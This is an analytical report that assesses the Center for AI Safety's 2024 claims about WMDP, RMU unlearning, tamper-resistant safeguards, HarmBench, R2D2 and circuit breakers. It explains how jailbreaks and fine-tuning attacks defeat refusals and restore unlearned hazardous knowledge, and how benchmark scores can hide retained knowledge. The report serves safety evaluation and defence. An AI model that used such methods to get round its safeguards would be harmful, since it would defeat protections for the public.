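# The Center for AI Safety's 2024 impact report: its claims and how they have held up

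## The Center for AI Safety, its 2024 review and its textbook

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence, supports other researchers who do the same, and campaigns for laws and public money to reduce those dangers. In December 2024 it published a review of its year. The main items were new tests and training methods to keep people from misusing AI models, a textbook, and a campaign for a California law.

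Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022, and Hendrycks directs it. Machine learning researchers already knew Hendrycks as the creator of MMLU, an exam-style test that became a standard measure of language models. The wider public learned of CAIS in May 2023, when it published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

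Two months later, researchers at CAIS and Carnegie Mellon University described an automatic way to break the safety training of chatbots. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests (refusal training), and an input that gets a model to answer one anyway is called a jailbreak. Much of CAIS's work in 2024 followed from how easy jailbreaking turned out to be.

Much of CAIS's early money came through Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker. It recommended $5.16 million in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety*, 2022) and about $4.03 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety*, 2023). In October 2023 it recommended a final $1.87 million and called it an "exit grant", enough for roughly a year of operations (Open Philanthropy, 2023). That year was ending as CAIS wrote its review, which closes with a request for donations.

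By then CAIS had other backers. A machine-written profile, Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, gives revenue of $10.2 million and an operating budget of $7.2 million for the 2024 filing year, with no single funder supplying half of the revenue. It names two large funders, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Both manage giving accounts for private donors, so their names reveal little about who gave the money.

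CAIS has since moved further into public campaigning. In October 2026 it announced three initiatives to mobilise creators and the music industry (Center for AI Safety, 2026). On a panel a month later, Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most capable models (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur on the same panel, replied that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

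### What CAIS claimed for 2024

CAIS sent the review to more than 24,000 newsletter subscribers on 19 December 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) divides the year's work into research, advocacy and field-building, by which CAIS means helping others do safety research. CAIS's website also lists a "2024 Impact Report" beside one for 2023. In November 2026, the menu on the Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* page still listed none for 2025.

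Most of the research concerned misuse. CAIS built WMDP, a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for making weapons, and HarmBench, a standard way to measure how well a model withstands jailbreaks. It also developed circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) when the model begins to produce something harmful. Another project tried to give open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, safeguards that retraining would not remove.

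One paper in the list, *Safetywashing*, criticized the field itself. CAIS researchers found that scores on most safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability and with the computing power used to train it. A developer can therefore report progress on "safety" when its model has only become more capable overall. CAIS says it does not pursue research that makes models safer only by making them more capable.

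The advocacy ran mostly through a linked organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed, and lobbied Congress to fund government work on AI safety. CAIS dated the fund's launch to 2024, but Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit filings, lists revenue of $718,870 for 2023. Still, 2024 is a fair date for the start of substantial activity. Siviq, a similar database, reports expenses of $2.39 million for that year, up about $2.26 million from the year before, implying that the fund spent only about $139,000 in 2023. Its revenue in 2024 was $3.58 million.

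The review consists almost entirely of counts of papers, citations, exam questions, signatures, phone calls to the governor and people at workshops. CAIS gave no costs for this work and did not estimate what would have happened without it. The missing estimate is the more serious omission, because the filings at least give total spending, while outsiders can't easily work out which papers would have appeared anyway.

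Counts do establish that the work exists, and four of the works counted (WMDP, HarmBench, circuit breakers and *Safetywashing*) passed peer review at ICML or NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences. Reviewers judge whether a method is new and the experiments are sound, but they cannot judge whether it lowers the risk of an attack. The few claims about use carry the most weight. For instance, CAIS wrote that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and an outsider can check that.

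### Computing power, prizes and an exam

The largest field-building project was a computer cluster, which CAIS lets academics use for free because they often cannot afford to run large models. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page describes it as 80 A100 GPUs, a type of Nvidia chip from 2020. By CAIS's count, about 350 researchers had used the cluster by the end of 2024 and had produced 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations. Of these, 77 came in 2024. They include work on both jailbreak attacks and defenses. One paper strengthens an existing automatic attack, and another trains models to withstand failures that their developers did not foresee. CAIS argued that such research would otherwise be too expensive. That must be true for some users, but the review has no data on how many had access to other machines.

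CAIS also ran SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes from Schmidt Sciences for new benchmarks in robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. By December, 120 researchers had registered. CAIS had also collected questions from over 1,200 contributors for Humanity's Last Exam, which was meant to be the hardest AI benchmark in the world, and expected results in early 2025. The exam is a little at odds with *Safetywashing*, since it measures capability by design. CAIS built it because models had become too capable for undergraduate-level tests to measure, and because it argued that nobody can oversee systems whose abilities they cannot track. This is a reasonable argument for the exam, but a higher score is not evidence that a model has become safer.

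### The textbook

A free preprint of the textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), went online on 1 November 2024. Taylor & Francis published the finished book the next month, with a free electronic edition. Hendrycks wrote it for advanced undergraduates, postgraduates and anyone else who wants an introduction to the subject. He assumes no previous study of AI or philosophy, and readers can skip the few formulas, which are included for precision.

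The book runs to almost 500 pages before the references, in three parts. Part one sorts catastrophic risks by their source (malicious users, races between companies or armies, careless organisations, and AI systems that escape control) and explains how current systems work. Part two covers how to make AI systems safe and borrows heavily from older engineering. An elevator's brakes clamp shut when the cable loses tension, so the cabin is safe even when the machinery fails. Hendrycks suggests an equivalent for AI, a component that halts a system's decisions when its confidence drops too low. The book contrasts this with the *Titanic*, which had watertight compartments to prevent sinking but too few lifeboats when it sank. Part three turns to ethics, game theory and government.

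In the review, CAIS called this "the first comprehensive textbook" on AI safety that people outside machine learning can follow. Hendrycks is more modest in the introduction, where he says the book is not a definitive guide to all AI risks. It largely leaves out misinformation, invasions of privacy and environmental damage, on the grounds that others have covered them well. The claim to be comprehensive therefore applies to large-scale and catastrophic risk, which the book covers from a wide range of disciplines. Whether it is the first depends on the word "textbook", since general readers already had plenty of books about the dangers of AI by 2024. Hendrycks claims to add a single text that brings the relevant disciplines together, which is plausible but is his own judgement of the field.

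CAIS cited the book's quality by quoting Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who called it "an important resource". The quotation also appears among the endorsements at the front of the book. A more telling endorsement there comes from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, who recommends the book even to readers who disagree with some of its arguments. Such endorsements show that serious people were willing to support the book publicly, but they are weak evidence of how well it teaches.

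CAIS also launched an online course based on the book and reported 240 participants, but did not say how many finished. The course website (Hendrycks, 2024) lists the topics and offers the text free, with an audiobook, but has no enrolment figures.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The most useful thing in the book for judging the rest of CAIS's work is a formula for risk. The simple version multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity. Hendrycks then adds two more factors and sums over every hazardous event *h*:

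$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{h} P(h) \times \text{severity}(h) \times \text{exposure}(h) \times \text{vulnerability}(h)$$

The book uses a slippery floor as its example. Probability is how likely someone walking on it is to slip, and severity is how hard the floor is. Together they make up the hazard level, which is a property of the floor. Exposure is how many people cross the floor and how long it stays wet. Vulnerability depends on who falls, since older people's bones break more easily. An exercise on the book's website, *Risk Decomposition*, applies the same terms to icy roads, where grit lowers the hazard, staying at home lowers exposure, and a seatbelt lowers vulnerability.

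Hendrycks matches each factor with a field of AI research. Robustness lowers a model's vulnerability to attack, monitoring lowers exposure, and control lowers the hazard level by making the model itself less dangerous. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, falls under robustness. Hendrycks describes unlearning, which is further training that removes chosen knowledge from a finished model, as a way to reduce hazards. The passage does not classify input filters, which block suspicious requests before they reach the model, or circuit breakers, which act on the model's internal workings. Filters fit best under exposure. Circuit breakers fit under hazard, because the book's own examples of control also act on a model's internal workings.

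In a hypothetical case, a model receives 1,000 requests for help with a weapon each year, 10% of them get past its refusals, one answer in 1,000 leads to an attack, and each attack does $100 million of damage. The expected loss is the product of these factors, 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 × $100 million, or $10 million a year.

| Defence | Factor it lowers | Assumed change | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
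| None | | | $10 million |
| Input filter | Exposure | 1,000 requests to 100 | $1 million |
| Adversarial training | Vulnerability | 10% success to 2% | $2 million |
| Unlearning or circuit breakers | Hazard | 1 attack in 1,000 answers to 1 in 5,000 | $2 million |
| One defence of each type | All | All of the above | $40,000 |

The last row supports using several defences at once, but it overstates their combined benefit, because multiplying the improvements assumes that each defence works as well on the requests the others let through. The 100 requests that get past the filter probably come from the most skilled attackers. If these attackers still succeed 10% of the time, the adversarial training has had no effect on them and the loss is $200,000, five times the figure in the table. Hendrycks warns in general terms that layers of defence can interact, and says that the formula is a guide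 to which changes help and is not meant to be rigorous.

The scheme is also inconsistent about who is vulnerable. In the slippery-floor example, it is the person who gets hurt. In the AI version, it is the model, which is not harmed when a jailbreak succeeds, and the equation leaves out the people the weapon might kill. Partly for this reason, some defences could go in more than one row. A circuit breaker reduces hazard because it spoils the answer after a jailbreak has beaten the model's refusals, but it appears to reduce vulnerability if it is measured by the share of attacks that succeed. The classification is still useful because it makes people ask what an attacker would have to do to get around each defence.

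The answer differs most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without the input filter and train it further to weaken its refusals. Hendrycks says an advantage of unlearning is that it doesn't depend on the filter or the refusals. But he says unlearning is worth much less if a model can easily relearn the missing knowledge from a small amount of data.

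## Removing hazardous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark and unlearning

In March 2024 CAIS released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests AI models for knowledge that would help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It also released a training method for erasing that knowledge. CAIS's partners were Scale AI, which supplies training data, and a group of academics and consultants. Researchers still use the test. The training method lowers a model's score on it but leaves much of the knowledge in the model, as the method's inventors suspected it might.

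### What WMDP measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark's 3,668 four-option questions cost more than $200,000 to write. Of these, 1,987 cover cybersecurity, 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry. The writers started from threat models, which set out the stages an attacker would have to go through, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

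A public exam on weapons could help someone build a weapon. The questions therefore cover knowledge that is a precursor to, a component of or closely related to the dangerous knowledge. For example, research on making pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export controls.

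Using WMDP to test unlearning only works if scores on its substitute questions reflect hazardous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues checked this for biology with 122 sensitive questions they had held back. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. That is decent evidence for biology, but it comes from a single model, and they ran no such check for chemistry or cybersecurity.

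Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The inference from a low score is much weaker after unlearning, which trains a model specifically to score badly, because the model may still have the knowledge.

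The benchmark's first release had 4,157 questions and came with an unlearning method called CUT, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement page, *The WMDP Benchmark*. By the time the paper appeared at ICML that summer, the researchers had reduced the benchmark to its present size and replaced CUT with a simpler method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning).

### How RMU works

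A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and later layers use these activations as input. RMU retrains the model so that its activations on hazardous text become useless to the later layers.

The researchers keep one frozen copy of the model and train another. They need a "forget" set of hazardous text, which for biology consists of the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions, and a "retain" set of ordinary text, for which they use Wikipedia articles. The exam questions themselves are in neither. They then draw a random vector **u** of length 1, which stays the same throughout training, and choose a number *c* that sets how far out the target lies. The forget loss is the average squared distance between the trained copy's activations on hazardous text and that target:

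$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the trained copy's activations for token *t* at one chosen layer, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the passage. Making this loss smaller pulls every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point. The retain loss penalises the trained copy for drifting away from the frozen one on ordinary text:

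$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where α sets how much the ordinary text counts. For Zephyr-7B, α was 1,200. It has to be so large because damage to the model's handling of ordinary text otherwise adds very little to the loss. In a simplified example where activations have only two numbers and the target is (6, 8), a hazardous token at (1, 2) adds 25 + 36 = 61 to the loss. An ordinary token that has drifted from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2) adds only 0.01, which α raises to 12.

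CUT, the earlier method, pushed activations in a direction that was supposed to resemble a novice's. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue from the time of the release, therefore said that CUT trains models "to behave like novices". But when Li and colleagues analyzed the method, they found that it worked by making the activations larger, and that a random direction worked just as well. I therefore think "novice" is the wrong description.

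An RMU model under attack produced gibberish rather than the wrong but fluent answers a novice would give. CAIS researchers later developed RMU's approach into circuit breakers.

### What the model loses

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B. Guessing scores 25% on each test, so the last column gives the share of the score above 25% that unlearning removed. For WMDP biology, that share is (63.7 − 31.2) / (63.7 − 25), or 84%.

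| Test | Before RMU | After RMU | Above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 84% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 83% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 3% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 11% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 97% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50% |

RMU did far better than the three older methods in the comparison. The best of these on biology, SCRUB, lowered the WMDP score only to 43.8% and left the model largely unable to hold a conversation.

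The MMLU average understates the loss of useful knowledge, however. Virology and computer security are only two of its 57 subjects, so the model could lose nearly everything it knew about introductory virology while the average fell by one point. Li and colleagues blame the retain set, since general Wikipedia text gives the training little guidance about which virology to keep. They suggest that developers give vetted users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original model. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

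To test whether the knowledge was actually gone, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automatic jailbreak on a larger model, Yi-34B, though on only two questions. It succeeded against the original version in under 50 steps and got nothing useful from the unlearned version in 2,500. But the researchers wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they retrained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts, its score recovered.

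CAIS said on its announcement page that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", but acknowledged in its newsletter that retraining brings the knowledge back and that CUT therefore does not reduce the risk from open models.

### Removed, hidden or never learned

A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the relevant knowledge, because unlearning removed that knowledge from its parameters, or because the knowledge is still there but the model cannot normally use it. All three cases can produce the same WMDP score, but they differ greatly in how well they hold up against an attacker who can retrain the model.

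Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has truly removed that fact, the model's parameters should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then unlearned it. In symbols, where θ stands for the original parameters, *U* for the unlearning procedure and *Y* for the correct answer:

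$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

The left side is the mutual information, or how much the unlearned parameters reveal about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models and then asked about facts that the retraining had not supplied and that nobody could infer from it. Any such fact the model recovered must have remained in its parameters. Retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy on knowledge from the model's original training with each of the three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU. They got a similar result on the model that Li and colleagues had released.

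The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because it is a ratio of raw accuracies, which include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, recovering 88% of that means scoring about 53%. That is four-fifths of the original score above chance, so most of the knowledge still came back. The test can also prove only that knowledge was hidden, not that it was removed, because a different attack might recover what this one missed.

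Deeb and Roger cite work in which people used hand-written jailbreaks to get hazardous information out of RMU models, even though the models resisted many automatic ones. Nathaniel Li led that work and also led the WMDP paper. Before the year ended, it had contradicted the announcement's claim that "even jailbreaking fails". It also weakens a reply CAIS could make, that it designed RMU for closed models, where the developer controls all retraining and can unlearn again afterwards. Hidden knowledge might be safe enough in those models, but only if jailbreaks can't reach it.

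Truly removing the knowledge might not be enough either. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can rebuild a dangerous ability from the harmless knowledge it keeps. Removing enough to prevent this would also remove much that doctors and security engineers need. The researchers consider unlearning better suited to privacy, where the aim is to delete particular records rather than a general ability. Their argument seems broadly right to me, and it should get stronger as models get better at reasoning.

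The alternative to unlearning is to filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is practical, with filtering that took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Deeb and Roger had dismissed the approach as impractical because training datasets are so large. O'Brien and colleagues flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms from CAIS's own biology forget set. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data.

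The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But circuit breakers quickly stopped working under retraining, even on harmless Wikipedia text.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breakers helped with this, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Filtering also doesn't help with models that have already been trained. The models in the study were small and far from the state of the art.

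O'Brien and colleagues also found that a test-taker with no knowledge of biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. They built a stricter subset by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273 questions.

A model ignorant of biology could still get 46% by picking the longest answer, yet RMU pushed Zephyr-7B's score down to 31.2%. That suggests RMU also impaired the model's ability to use such cues, which is easier to explain by disrupted activations than by missing facts. The longest-answer shortcut may also make filtering look less effective than it is. Circuit breakers beat filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but filtering did slightly better when O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, without showing the model the options.

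### The claim that adversaries "cannot remove" safeguards

The Center for AI Safety knew that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, was the main problem for open-weight models, and worked on it. In its review, it said it had developed safeguards "such that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after fine-tuning".

The method is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each step, the developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model, measures how far the attack succeeded, and adjusts the original parameters so that the same attack would work less well. A second term preserves the model's other abilities:

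$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is small when the safeguard still works after the attack, and the two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness. The method is adversarial training in which the attacks change the model's parameters instead of its input.

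TAR was clearly better than RMU at resisting retraining. In the revised paper, an unprotected Llama-3-8B model scored 70.5% on WMDP biology. With RMU the score was 31.2%, but it rose to an average of 64.9% across 26 retraining attacks. With TAR it rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss of about 30% of the score above chance, whereas RMU lowered it by 1.5 points. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals instead of the removal of knowledge, the model still fulfilled 63.9% of harmful requests after tampering, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

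In the first version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues described safeguards that survive "thousands of steps" of retraining. In the revised version, they use attacks that run for 500 steps by default and acknowledge that TAR resists some kinds of retraining better than others.

Outsiders were more sceptical. In the same month as CAIS's review, Qi, Wei and colleagues examined several such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and cautioned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi's group and a later evaluation found that TAR struggled to resist retraining and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. This was part of the reason O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison. The revised TAR paper cites Qi's group and thanks several of its members for discussions.

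"Cannot remove" was therefore wrong when CAIS published it. CAIS could fairly have said that TAR makes many retraining attacks fail but substantially degrades the model. The review's next sentence says more carefully that open-weight models would become much more viable "if we can robustly remove hazardous knowledge".

### Is WMDP a safety benchmark?

CAIS's *Safetywashing* paper offers a way to check whether a safety test measures anything besides general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, put the scores of many models on twelve ordinary capability tests into a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then found the single weighting of the tests, $PC_1$, that best captures how the models differ. Each model's capability score is its row of results combined with those weights:

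$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

For chat models, this one number accounts for about 71% of the variation in the table. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by safety test score, then calculated how closely the two rankings agree (the Spearman correlation). They count anything below 40% as low. MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to measure alignment, had a correlation of 78.7%, close to the 81.5% between the mathematics sections of two US college entrance exams.

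WMDP is different because a high score is bad. Ren and colleagues flip such scores so that higher always means safer, so a negative correlation with capabilities means that models become less safe as they become more capable. The four unmodified models in the WMDP paper show this pattern. From weakest to strongest on MMLU, they are Zephyr-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B and GPT-4, and their WMDP biology scores rise in the same order, from 63.7% to 82.2%. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, but one would expect more capable models to score higher on an advanced biology exam.

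Developers therefore cannot safetywash with WMDP just by training a larger model, since larger models normally score higher on it, which counts as worse. They can still mislead by hiding a model's hazardous knowledge and presenting the lower score as evidence that the knowledge was removed. Comparing WMDP and MMLU scores does not reveal this, because RMU passes that comparison easily.

### WMDP in 2025 and 2026

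WMDP has become less useful for judging how dangerous the best models are. GPT-4 already scored 82.2% on the biology questions in 2024, which left little room for stronger models to stand out. Developers now also ask questions that are harder to test with an exam. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Judging this requires testing more than recall, since they note that real assistance may depend on interpreting images and using tools. Other researchers have built harder biology tests that include images, or have had teams act out the planning of an attack.

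Some developers also say they filter harmful material out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues list several, but none had disclosed exactly what it removed or how it checked the result.

WMDP remains a standard test in unlearning research. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, use it to evaluate small add-on modules that scramble a model's activations on unwanted topics while leaving the original parameters unchanged. They report better forgetting than existing methods, but note that removing the modules restores the original computation, so in an open-weight model the method by design hides knowledge rather than removing it. Tests of durability have begun to improve. *TamperTest*, a framework for open-weight models, tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout retraining, whereas earlier evaluations usually compared only the start and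 the end.

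## Blocking harmful answers: HarmBench and circuit breakers

Unlearning leaves much of a model's hazardous knowledge in place, so developers also need ways to stop the model from sharing it. In February 2024, CAIS released HarmBench, which measures how often jailbreaks succeed. In June, it released circuit breakers, which are meant to block jailbreaks. Researchers still use HarmBench, although its automatic grader is less reliable than it first appeared. Circuit breakers stop many jailbreaks but far from all. Google has put a related technique into its Gemini models.

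### What HarmBench standardised

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. By 2023 several groups had automated it, but their results were hard to compare. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier papers scored attacks in at least nine ways and rarely compared the same methods. Even the amount of text a model could write before grading changed an attack's measured success by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes that length at 512 tokens.

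HarmBench has 510 harmful requests: 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material and 110 come with an image. One request supplies a voter's profile and asks for a personal email spreading a false story about election fraud. The researchers began with the usage policies of four AI companies and left out requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as help with encryption code. They also wanted requests that a search engine could not easily satisfy. In a small check, one researcher using Google could fulfil half of a sample of requests from AdvBench, an older dataset, but none of a sample of HarmBench's requests with background material.

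The main measure is the attack success rate. For a harmful request *y*, an attack *g* writes *N* prompts, and a grader *c* gives each of the model's answers a 1 if it complies and a 0 if it does not:

$$\text{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i),\, y)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the answer of model *f* to prompt $x_i$. For most requests the grader is a language model, a version of Llama 2 13B that the researchers trained for this purpose. They wanted an open-weight grader because a company can change or withdraw a closed one. The grader counts any clear attempt to fulfill the request as a successful attack, so a model fails the test even if the malicious code it writes is full of errors. HarmBench therefore measures how easily an attacker gets past a model's refusals (vulnerability, in the textbook's terms), not how much harm the answer could do.

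Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Larger models were no harder to jailbreak than smaller ones from the same family, but resistance varied widely between families. This suggests that training matters much more than size, and that a developer could not do well on HarmBench merely by building a bigger model, the approach that the *Safetywashing* paper warned about.

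The grader now looks like the weakest part of the benchmark. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four models gave to 100 of HarmBench's requests, mostly under attack. On a sample split equally between harmful and harmless answers, four automatic graders, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's grader was right 45% of the time on some of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

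That test was harsh because people labelled only answers that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. But the hard cases can determine which attack or defence looks best. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for answers wrongly marked as harmful. Small differences between HarmBench scores therefore mean little unless people have checked the answers.

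HarmBench is still widely used. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a standardised framework, and the critical audit used its requests partly because they were well established.

### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues also used HarmBench to develop a defence, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which is a form of adversarial training. They trained it against GCG, the automatic jailbreak that researchers at CAIS and Carnegie Mellon had described in 2023. GCG was too slow to run from scratch at every training step, since a single jailbreak for a model of 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes. They therefore kept a pool of 180 unfinished jailbreaks. At each step they improved eight of these against the current version of the model, then adjusted the model with two losses:

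$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log(1 - p_{\text{comply}}) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_{\text{refuse}}$$

The first probability is the model's chance of producing the compliant words the jailbreak aims for, and the second is its chance of producing a fixed refusal. The "away" loss falls from 2.30 to 0.11 as the first probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A further loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful as a chatbot.

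GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the next best model. CAIS wrote in its review that the method "outperformed prior defenses", which is true for GCG. Averaged over all attacks, R2D2 came third, behind two Llama 2 models with ordinary safety training. The method helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG, a common weakness of adversarial training.

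### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Center for AI Safety also wrote that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes "relied on HarmBench" when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their joint technical report describes tests of the upgraded model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The institutes tested it on biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards, and used HarmBench as part of the safeguards tests.

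US AISI took its harmful requests from three of HarmBench's seven subject categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities. It wrote its own grader, which scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and calibrated it on 50 answers that staff had graded by hand.

UK AISI used the same three categories, but HarmBench was only one of its four datasets. The others were a private set of questions about criminal activity, a set of harmless science questions for checking whether a jailbreak makes the model less capable, and AgentHarm, which UK AISI had built with the company Gray Swan AI to test whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using software tools. UK AISI too used its own grader, and staff checked samples of the answers marked as compliant.

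US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that jailbreaks could routinely get past the safeguards the institutes tested.

Saying that the institutes "relied on" HarmBench is fair for US AISI's safeguards test, which took its harmful requests from HarmBench, but generous for UK AISI's. Common scoring was much of the reason for having a standard, but neither institute used HarmBench's grader, so their scores can't be compared directly with those in the HarmBench paper.

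The US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now has its own test questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese open-weight model, measured safeguards with 30 private requests about cyberattacks and a private set of biology questions. Because the questions are private, developers cannot train on them.

### How circuit breakers work

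A model trained to refuse usually does so at the start of its answer. If a jailbreak gets it past that point, little may stop it from finishing. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) therefore targets the activations that lead to harmful text, whatever prompt produced them. Its method builds on RMU, the unlearning technique from the WMDP paper.

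They start with two sets of training text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. They remove examples that closely resemble HarmBench's plain requests so that the benchmark remains a fair test. If the model to be protected already refuses well, they delete the request and keep only the harmful answer, because the model's refusal would otherwise prevent training from reaching the activations involved in producing harmful answers.

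The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers added examples of proper refusals for Llama-3-8B so that the model would not lose the ability to refuse.

As with RMU, they keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. On harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss compares the activations of the old and new models:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{h_{\text{old}}(x_s)\cdot h_{\text{new}}(x_s)}{\|h_{\text{old}}(x_s)\|\;\|h_{\text{new}}(x_s)\|}\right)$$

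The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the activations had only two numbers and the old model's were (3, 4). If the new model's are (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the loss is high. If they are (−4, 3), the cosine is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0, and the harmful text no longer produces anything like the old activations. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so (−3, −4), which points the opposite way and has a cosine of −1, also gives a loss of zero. Training therefore does not push the vectors further apart than a right angle.

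On retain text $x_r$, the loss is the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\|_2$$

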